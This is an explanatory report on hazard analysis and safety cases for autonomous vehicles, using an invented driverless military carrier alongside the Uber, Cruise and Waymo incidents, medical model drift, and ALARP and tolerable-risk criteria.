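If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, the carrier makes about 100 needless stops for each necessary one, or three to four needless stops an hour. Another truck may run into the stopped carrier. Soldiers who work with it may learn to ignore its alarms, or find the switch that disables the guard. Hostile people could set off the guard to keep the carrier from moving. Bloomfield and colleagues list both overzealous guards and guards that are not sensitive enough as defeaters for the monitor, and suggest analysing the trade-off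 for the system as a whole.

One remedy is for the guard to act only after two alarms in a row, though this delays the carrier's response to a real danger by a second. If false alarms were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to one in a million, and most confirmed alarms would be real, provided the dangers lasted long enough for both checks. But false alarms are rarely independent, since a plastic bag that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble one in the next.

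### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber's engineers made a similar trade-off because they worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. When their automated system detected one, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression", and the operator received no alert when it began.

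The worry about needless braking was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is likely to be rear-ended more often. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber vehicle. The NTSB did not attribute these to needless braking.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crossing. An automated car travelling at about 44 miles per hour first detected her by radar 5.6 seconds before impact. Its system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then several times as one or the other, and then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it often treated her as a stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could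 not have assigned her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and action suppression began. The car covered nearly 19 metres during the next second. The permitted braking was too weak to prevent a collision both when suppression began and when it ended. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

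Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have brought the impact speed below 20 miles per hour, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The actual reduction would have been smaller because Uber separately limited how fast the braking force could build up.

Two other controls could have acted, the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed ideal sensors, but a British organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated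 the conditions on a test track and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

The remaining control was the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, until about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. Uber had put two operators in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person because a new tablet had made it easier to log events.

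If Uber had followed the advice to "review all controls for secondary failures" but reviewed only emergency braking, it would have found false alarms, which it had already identified. The harm came from action suppression, Uber's remedy for those false alarms. Action suppression was also a control, and its obvious failure was that it would delay braking when the danger was real. Uber relied on the operator to cover that failure, so a useful review would also have checked whether an operator without an alert could take over within a second.

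Adelard's wording has another gap. It covers the controls a system has, but not those that have been removed, and Uber had removed two. Each removal had a technical or practical reason, and someone reviewing them separately might have approved both. A joint review would have shown that they left one person's attention as the only control in any emergency beyond the braking limits.

Uber and Volvo had judged it infeasible to run the two braking systems together. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, both systems were running, because Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars. Uber had also begun to phase out action suppression, allowed the car to brake to soften an impact, kept the movement history of reclassified objects and brought back the second operator. Some of this work was surely difficult, but at least one control that had seemed infeasible was only inconvenient.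 A team that records "no feasible control" should therefore write down what would have to change for the control to become feasible.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The car in Tempe did too little, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved again when it should have stayed still.

A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the engineering firm Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked her up to that point. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. It ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

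Pulling over was a recovery action, which Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software's Collision Detection Subsystem detected a collision and chose what to do next. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The aim was to reduce both risk and disruption.

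The subsystem chose its response according to the type of collision, and Exponent found that it had classified a frontal impact as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports two further errors from the same review. The taxi did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it may have had little need to move. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked her. She had also fallen out of view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

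The collision was another shared cause, because it both triggered the recovery action and put the woman where the sensors were least able to detect her. The software therefore had to choose between moving and staying when its information was unusually poor. A test of the pull-over manoeuvre on an undamaged car with a clear road around it would not have revealed the problem.

A review of secondary failures could have found this one by examining the manoeuvre in the conditions that trigger it. The manoeuvre follows a collision, and a pedestrian who has just been hit may be under the car. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a reviewer thinking mainly about collisions between cars could have missed it. But pedestrians are expected in city traffic, and the guide-word question "what if the car does this when it should not?" leads to this case in a few steps.

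The reviewer would then have to compare the two mistakes. A car that stays put unnecessarily blocks a lane, may delay an ambulance and could be hit from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that people had complained about stranded Cruise vehicles almost since the service began in summer 2022. But if the car moves with someone underneath, it may kill that person. Suppose only one collision in 200 leaves a person under the car, and moving in such a case does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. Then moving without checking does about five times as much expected harm as staying. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a car should stay still after a collision unless it has good evidence that nobody is under or against it.

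A hazard analysis might list remote staff as an operational control that replaces the driver. Cruise had staff who could assist its cars remotely, but they did not prevent one of the cars from dragging a pedestrian. Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. If a safety case relies on remote staff, it should include evidence of what appears on their screens and how soon, and the system should record both.

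Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA (2023) described the consequence of the defect as extra movement that could increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. In a later document, NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the vehicle's path. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the defect had been present for up to two years before it caused this injury. Rare failures of a control can easily stay hidden that long, because they can occur only when the control is needed.

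The crash also damaged the company. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the department said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), drawing on the outside reviews that Cruise commissioned, reports that many leaders lost their jobs and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

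### Reviewing a control for secondary failures

Adelard's mitigation is one line long, and the two crashes suggest what a team should add. The table gives invented answers to some questions about the separate proximity sensor that cuts the carrier's motor when something comes too close.

| Question about the control | Possible answer for the proximity sensor |
|---|---|
| What happens if it acts without need? | The carrier stops suddenly on a road and the truck behind hits it |
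| What happens if it acts correctly at a bad moment? | The carrier loses power on a slope and rolls back |
| What does the triggering event do to the information it needs? | A collision bends the sensor, so the area in front appears clear |
| Which other controls does it switch off or delay? | Cutting the power also disables the radio link to the remote operator |
| What acts if it holds back, and how quickly? | The remote operator, who needs several seconds to understand the scene |
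| Who could trigger it on purpose? | Anyone who stands in front of the carrier and wants its load |

Some of these answers lead to simple fixes, such as a brake that engages when the power fails or a separate battery for the radio. Others expose a conflict. For example, making the sensor less sensitive reduces sudden stops but increases the chance of hitting someone. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend simulating the wider system early in design to examine such trade-offs, which here means modelling the truck behind as well as the carrier.

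The team should repeat the review whenever it removes a control, changes a threshold or gives one person the work of two, since any of these can turn a tolerable failure into a fatal one. Every fix is also a new control, so the team should ask the same questions about it. This could go on forever, but a team can reasonably stop when the remaining failures are clearly less harmful than the original hazard. A carrier that sometimes stands still for no reason meets that standard in a fenced yard, but may not on a public road at night.

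## What if the hazards change with the place and manner of use?

A hazard analysis of the carrier in its fenced yard can be correct on the day the duty holder accepts it and wrong a year later, without anyone having made a mistake. The analysts studied one vehicle with one version of its software, in one place, among people who behaved in a certain way. When any of these changes, their list of hazards may no longer fit. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this as a doubt about CH1.4 and CH1.5, the claims that the analysts found all relevant scenarios and all credible causes. (Analysts can also miss hazards in an environment that never changes, which is a separate problem.)

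### How an analysis goes out of date

Suppose the army moves the carrier from its yard to a supply route through a village, where children chase it, dogs sleep in the road and a market fills the street once a week. The move creates new hazardous scenarios. It also adds causes to hazards that the analysts already knew about, since market stalls are new to the camera software, which may not detect a person behind one. Even the original yard is a new environment in January, with snow on the ground and darkness by late afternoon, if the team analysed the vehicle in June.

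A software update can invalidate the analysis even if the yard stays the same. Developers retrain the camera software so that the carrier stops less often for tall grass, and the new version misses some crouching soldiers that the old one recognised. The update can also stop unchanged parts from working properly, such as a guard whose confidence threshold the team set for the old network. While the army updates its fleet, carriers running both versions share the track. A carrier still running the old version may hit an updated one that brakes harder, because its following distance assumes gentler braking.

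Drift is a gradual change in the conditions in which a learned component is used, away from the data its developers trained and tested it on. For example, the carrier's lens may get scratched, its range finder may lose calibration, or the soldiers may get uniforms in a new pattern. The correct answer can also change while the image stays the same. If the unit starts using a raised palm to mean "come forward" instead of "halt", the software will misread the gesture every time, but a test on the old images will still give the old score.

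People may also behave differently once they know a vehicle is autonomous, as Bloomfield and colleagues mention. Soldiers who come to expect the carrier to stop for them will start to walk in front of it. Suppose it fails to stop once in every 10,000 times. If people step out ten times a day, the expected interval between failures is 1,000 days. If they become confident and step out 200 times a day, the interval falls to 50 days, even though the carrier is no more likely to fail each time.

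### Defining the domain and staying inside it

The proposed mitigations depend on the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system may work. The domain might limit the carrier to gravel tracks and mown grass inside the fence, in daylight, without standing water, at up to 10 kilometres per hour, with only trained soldiers present. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, developers often sort the scenarios in a domain by frequency and criticality, and base their simulations and hazard analysis on them. The safety case then claims only that the carrier is acceptably safe within its domain.

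Before the carrier goes to the village, the team should review the hazard analysis by listing the differences between the two places and asking which hazards, causes and controls each one affects. For example, the fence was a control, and the village doesn't have one. This mitigation depends on somebody noticing that the environment is new. The team will review the analysis before a posting abroad, but may not think to do so when winter arrives.

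Adelard also suggests defining the permitted environment strictly and checking it before each mission. "The operator can see the marker post 100 metres away" is a better definition than "good visibility" because it has a yes or no answer, while two operators may judge "good visibility" differently. But fog can form after the check, so someone or something must keep checking during the mission.

The remaining mitigation is to limit use in the new environment. For instance, an escort could walk ahead of the carrier on its first 50 trips through the village. The team should decide in advance what it needs to observe before it withdraws the escort, because otherwise teams tend to drop such limits once they become inconvenient.

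### When the system can't tell that it has left

Machines can easily enforce some limits, such as staying inside a fence, which the carrier can check by satellite positioning. "No untrained people" is much harder to enforce, because the carrier would have to recognise them with the same camera software whose weaknesses made the limit necessary. If the software misses a child, no guard trips, no recovery action starts and the carrier keeps its normal speed. The claim that the carrier is safe within its domain remains true, but it no longer applies because the carrier is operating outside that domain.

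Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, faced a version of this problem on freeways. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

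On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, published in The Straits Times. Six days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that its corrective action works. Waymo said the November incidents in construction zones caused no injuries or collisions, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

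Waymo's freeway restrictions worked while they lasted, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. After Waymo lifted them, safety again depended on the cars detecting the zones or being warned about them. Warnings are better for planned roadworks, because the road authority knows the location in advance and the car doesn't have to infer it from cones. Waymo added such a measure in June, but it can't cover a closure that nobody has announced.

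Detecting a hazard isn't sufficient either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that on 20 April 2026 one of its empty taxis came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the domain this way was evidently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May when its taxis were entering flooded streets. It also mentions taxis shutting down in a San Francisco power cut, another change in conditions on roads where the cars already drove.

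### Adelard's template for change

The hazard analysis template has only one row about changing hazards, but Bloomfield and colleagues devote a separate template to adaptation. That template's top claim is that the deployed system will continue to be safe and effective. They divide this claim into three, following an international standard on "open systems dependability", which concerns systems that keep changing.

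The first, CF1.1, is that the agreed changes are adequate. Before retraining the carrier's camera software, the team assesses how the change would affect the requirements and the hazards, including those of parts the team doesn't intend to modify. For example, a new network may need a new guard. The team should also assess the risk of leaving the software unchanged, which may be greater if the current version has a critical flaw.

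CF1.2 is that the team implements and deploys the changes correctly. Regression tests, which repeat old tests on new software, should show that the retrained network performs at least as well as its predecessor. Since the effects of retraining are hard to predict, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a phased release, starting with a few carriers in limited use. The team must also revise the safety case, get it approved again, and show that old and new versions can work together safely. Their worked diagram leaves the doubt about re-verification open as an undercutting defeater, since the new tests may not be enough to remove it.

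CF1.3 is that the infrastructure for change is adequate. It has to handle events at very different speeds. An attack on the carrier needs an immediate response, security updates allow more time, and new legislation allows more still. Changes to maps or communications take longer because several organisations have to agree. As well as responding to events, the team should periodically compare incident reports with the hazard log to check whether the assumptions about frequency still hold. The procedures for managing change will also need to change, as will the procedures for changing them. Bloomfield and colleagues avoid an endless argument by stopping after one such level.

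### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and moved it off to clear the path. A team that tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate could easily have missed this. Replaying recorded encounters with stopped buses might have exposed it, provided the simulated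 wait was long enough for the car to move off.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. Its engineers investigated a rise in these cases in October and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believes the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

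The Austin Independent School District disagreed that the problem was solved. In a letter of 20 November, it counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates, and in one a student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the new software, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

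NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the January events, which had a different immediate cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but fixing the car's reasoning about blocking buses would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

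On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the car and issuing a ticket, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

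The update probably caused some of the violations, since Waymo identified a mechanism and saw the rate rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it already considered similar earlier incidents likely, given how far Waymo's cars had driven. A team that blames a hazard on an update should therefore check whether removing the faulty change removes the hazard, and keep the defeater open until it knows.

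### The Epic sepsis model

In an older example from medicine, a model's performance did not carry over to a new place. Epic, a US company that supplies electronic patient records, developed a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 external validation, people other than the developer tested the model on their own patients, and it performed worse than Epic's figures had suggested. We can infer little from this about how later versions perform.

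As with the carrier's guard, a smaller share of alarms are real when the danger is rarer, so a hospital can get worse results than the developer even if the model's error rates stay the same. In an invented example, a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. If one patient in ten has sepsis, 47% of the alarms are real, but if one in 50 has it, only 14% are. The error rates can also change, because hospitals differ in which tests they order and when they record the results. If doctors order a test because they already suspect sepsis, a model may learn to detect their suspicion, which adds little to what they know.

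The developer's figures for the carrier apply only to the developer's test site, so a unit that receives the carrier should repeat at least some of the tests with its own soldiers and on its own terrain.

### Keeping the safety case current

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, includes safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. For example, the carrier's safety case may assume that people step in front of it no more than ten times a day. The team can check this assumption against the carrier's logs every evening. If the count reaches 30, the risk estimate is too low by a factor of three, and the team can act before an accident.

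In the Waymo case, such monitoring led engineers to the fault through a rising rate of school bus events, but 38 days passed between the first known event and the decision to release a fix, and another 18 before every car had it. Indicators also detect only what somebody has chosen to measure, and no one at the yard will have set a threshold for a gesture whose meaning has changed. Gohar and colleagues similarly criticize systems that update safety cases from monitoring data, because they need triggers specified in advance and don't handle changes of context.

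The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review planned changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. After the review, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the agreed tests.

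A plan for the carrier might allow developers to retrain the camera software on new images, provided the new version misses no more people than the old one in any listed category. Switching to a different sensor would need a full review. The quality of such a plan depends on its tests. If Waymo had worked under such a plan, its new prediction method might well have counted as a permitted improvement, and testing would have revealed the school bus problem only if the plan required a test with stopped school buses.

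Change control plans don't address drift or soldiers who grow careless, because in those cases the manufacturer has changed nothing. Indicators can reveal both problems, but only after people have been exposed to the resulting hazards. The two mechanisms complement each other, so a plan could require the team to watch certain indicators after each update and return to the old version if one crosses its threshold.

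### When updates come faster than reviews

If developers retrain the carrier's software every week and a proper review takes six weeks, the approved safety case always describes a version that the carrier no longer runs. Bloomfield and colleagues list this problem among their defeaters for adaptation, describing it as change too frequent for the framework to capture. To mitigate it, they propose a safety monitor that continually checks performance and acceptable ranges within which parameters may change.

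Ranges work well for a parameter with a clear meaning. Reviewers can approve a range of stopping distances once, say 7 to 12 metres, and developers can then adjust the distance daily within it. A neural network's internal weights have no such meaning, so the ranges would have to apply to its measured behaviour, as in a change control plan. A monitor protects people only against dangers it can handle. Waymo made a similar argument when it told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. The absence of collisions is consistent with that, but a few dozen passes are weak evidence that the cars would avoid a child who runs out from behind a bus.

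A phased release is another answer, though it can miss a rare failure. Waymo received its 12 known citations within about seven weeks, when its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If Waymo had first released the software to 5% of its fleet, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week, and the expected wait for one citation would have been about 12 weeks. A four-week trial would have had around a 70% chance of producing no citations. The real figures would differ, since many violations go unrecorded and only some routes have school buses. A trial concentrated on school routes at the right hours would expose the fault much sooner than one spread across the fleet.

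When a doubt arises, developers can also restrict the system's use while they work on the fix. Waymo did this on the day of the flood. In Austin, the school district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance, and was still asking in January. Under such a restriction, a taxi company loses much of its business, and a military unit might lose a delivery it needs. But a restriction agreed in advance needs no new analysis of the software, so a duty holder can impose it the same afternoon, while reviewers take six weeks to assess the fix.

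## How much risk is tolerable, and who is exposed to it?

Restricting the carrier's hours and routes lowers the risk, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. That decision needs criteria, and two of Adelard's ten defeaters are reasons to doubt those criteria (CH1.1). Tolerable risk may be lower than for a traditional system, or hard to assess, and it may be unclear who counts as "involved" with a vehicle that has no operator.

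### Scoring one hazard

Suppose the hazard is that the carrier drives towards a crouching soldier without slowing. The team scores it on a risk matrix such as this invented one.

| Likelihood per year | Minor injury | Major injury or one death | Several deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (more than 1 in 10) | Tolerable if ALARP | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| Occasional (1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000) | Tolerable if ALARP | Intolerable | Intolerable |
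| Unlikely (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000) | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Intolerable |
| Remote (less than 1 in 100,000) | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP |

The three verdicts follow a scheme that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, developed for nuclear power stations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies it to chemical sites. An operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date codes and good practice is normally enough. For a risk in between, the operator must show that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE has since withdrawn this document, but newer industry guidance still uses its central test.

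Say a soldier crouches in the path of one carrier 50 times a year, the camera software misses one such soldier in 100, and a missed soldier fails to get clear one time in 20. The expected number of collisions is 50 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.025 per year, or one every 40 years. A collision would cause a major injury or a death, so the risk is "intolerable" under the matrix. The team adds a proximity sensor that cuts the motor and fails one time in 100. If the sensor and the camera fail independently, the likelihood falls to one in 4,000 per year, which is tolerable if ALARP.

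HSE summarises the ALARP test as two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The carrier's team could add a bumper strip that halves the remaining risk and costs £5,000 per vehicle, or £100,000 for a fleet of 20. At 0.00025 collisions per vehicle per year, the expected number over ten years is 20 × 10 × 0.00025 = 0.05, and the strips would prevent 0.025. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If every collision is fatal, the strips are worth about £41,000, so they cost 2.4 times their benefit.

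That doesn't excuse the team from fitting the strips. British practice requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE's guidelines do not define "gross". The withdrawn guidance assumed that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit starts at 1 and rises as the risk approaches the intolerable region. It mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but did not say how the ratio should rise. The team could leave the strips off if the limit were 2 but would have to fit them if it were 3. A risk of one in 4,000 is near the upper edge of its band, so a limit of 3 or more seems reasonable here, but this is a judgement and can't be calculated.

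### Where the scoring breaks down

Whether a risk is tolerable depends on the unit used to measure it. A risk of one in 4,000 per carrier is one in 200 for the fleet of 20, which is intolerable on the same matrix. If 50 soldiers share that risk equally, each faces one in 10,000 per year. A team can also lower every score by splitting one hazard into several, such as missing a crouching soldier, missing a kneeling one and missing a prone one. The criteria should therefore fix the unit before anyone scores a hazard, and they should cover the risk to each person as well as the total.

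A deeper problem is that no formula converts accuracy on images into the rate of dangerous failures per hour or per year that a risk matrix needs. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a developer could plausibly support the claim that a learned sensor identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second, but that figure doesn't determine how often the sensor will fail dangerously.

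For instance, the camera software may be right about 99% of images that contain a person. The camera takes ten images a second, and a soldier is in view for three seconds before the carrier has to brake, so the software has 30 chances to detect him. If its errors are independent, the probability of missing him every time is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. But if it always misses one kind of person, who makes up 1% of the test images, it will miss one soldier in 100 all 30 times. With 50 encounters a year, that is one complete miss every two years. The test score is the same in both cases. (Whether anyone can put a credible probability on such failures is a question in its own right.)

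Even a correct likelihood may not settle whether a risk is tolerable, because people may tolerate less risk from the driverless carrier than from a truck with a driver. Bloomfield and colleagues expect lower tolerance because of public perception, and also where early use is limited. HSE's framework allows for this by considering "societal concern" as well as the risk to individuals. Societal concern includes public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator, and HSE says it often plays a far greater role in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. A team that reuses the risk matrix from an older truck may therefore apply a limit that nobody has accepted for a driverless one.

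### Four competing criteria

Whether a carrier passes the ALARP test does not depend on how its risk compares with that of a human driver. It can fail even if it is ten times safer than a driven truck, and it can pass despite being more dangerous than the truck if its risk is below the limit and every further safety measure would cost far too much for the risk it removes.

Under a "positive risk balance", an automated vehicle is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than the average human driver. This has the advantage of counting casualties directly, but the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If, for example, these drivers did 10% of the driving and caused 40% of the crashes, the others would crash at two-thirds of the average rate. A vehicle 10% safer than average would crash about 35% more often than those others, so the roads would become more dangerous if it mainly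 replaced sober, attentive drivers.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and that they make British roads safer. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten draft principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the vehicle's design limits.

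The Department considered a numerical target and rejected it. British deployments will be too small for some time to give statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons, but the alternative relies on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers in tests will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. Machines can fail in ways that careful drivers don't. For example, Waymo cars in Austin stopped for school buses, as a careful driver would, but then drove past them.

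Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is judged acceptable. They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which is stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. But the article gives no figure or benchmark for acceptable risk, so much depends on who makes the judgement. The Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the carrier even in an EU country.

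The same vehicle can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles up to March 2026. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Both statements could be true, because a low average crash rate over all roads doesn't rule out a high risk in freeway construction zones.

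### The state of the British standard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which reviewed the law before the Act, had consulted on whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

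The consultation on the current draft opened on 17 June 2026 and has closed. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, by the technology trade body techUK, the Department will analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect. techUK supports both the standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets. A published summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework. Until then, there is no agreed test for whether a vehicle meets the legal aim of being "careful and competent".

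### How much safer do people want the vehicles to be?

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 4,566 participants, of how safe people require self-driving cars to be. For the first, YouGov recruited 2,000 Americans, chosen to be nationally representative, of whom 1,745 answered all the key questions. About half said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving taxi would have to be for them to ride in it. The rest answered the same question about a human taxi driver whose safety record they could see. All participants also estimated what share of accidents would be avoided if every American drove like them.

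In the survey, 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Among people asked about the self-driving taxi, those who thought their own driving was more than 10% safer than average had about a tenth of other people's odds of accepting a car that was 10% safer.

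Distrust of machines had a smaller effect. Shariff and colleagues found no significant difference in people's willingness to ride with the human driver or the machine at the 10% level, but people were more willing to ride with the human at the 75% and 90% levels. The first scale did not let people rate themselves below average, so the researchers repeated the survey with percentile ranks and again found inflated self-ratings. An experiment that tried to correct these self-ratings to lower people's demands had little success.

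This is only partly bias. If a minority of bad drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people really are safer than average, as the 90% were in the invented example above. But in that example they would have removed only a third of the crashes, whereas the median respondent claimed two-thirds.

Stated preferences are also a limited guide to tolerable risk. Nobody in the survey had to pay more, wait longer or give up a journey for the extra safety they demanded, and a slider from 0 to 100% made it easy to give a high answer. People may choose differently when they actually need a taxi. Most importantly, Shariff and colleagues asked people whether they would ride in the car. Pedestrians who encounter it at a crossing make no such choice, and we can't infer from the survey what level of safety they would demand.

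There is a little evidence about the views of people exposed to the risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. This may be because they suffer most from human drivers' mistakes. In six British workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, participants moderately supported a "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. Neither finding gives a number that a team could enter in a risk matrix.

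### When the average improves and someone's risk rises

In a hypothetical town, human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 on foot. Automated cars replace the human drivers, and the injuries fall to 30 in cars but rise to 40 on foot. The total is 30% lower, which satisfies a positive risk balance, but walking has become a third more dangerous. Most of the people who gained chose to use the cars.

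Developers can shift risk from one group to another without intending to. Uber's action suppression, for example, made rear-end collisions less likely but put pedestrians at greater risk.

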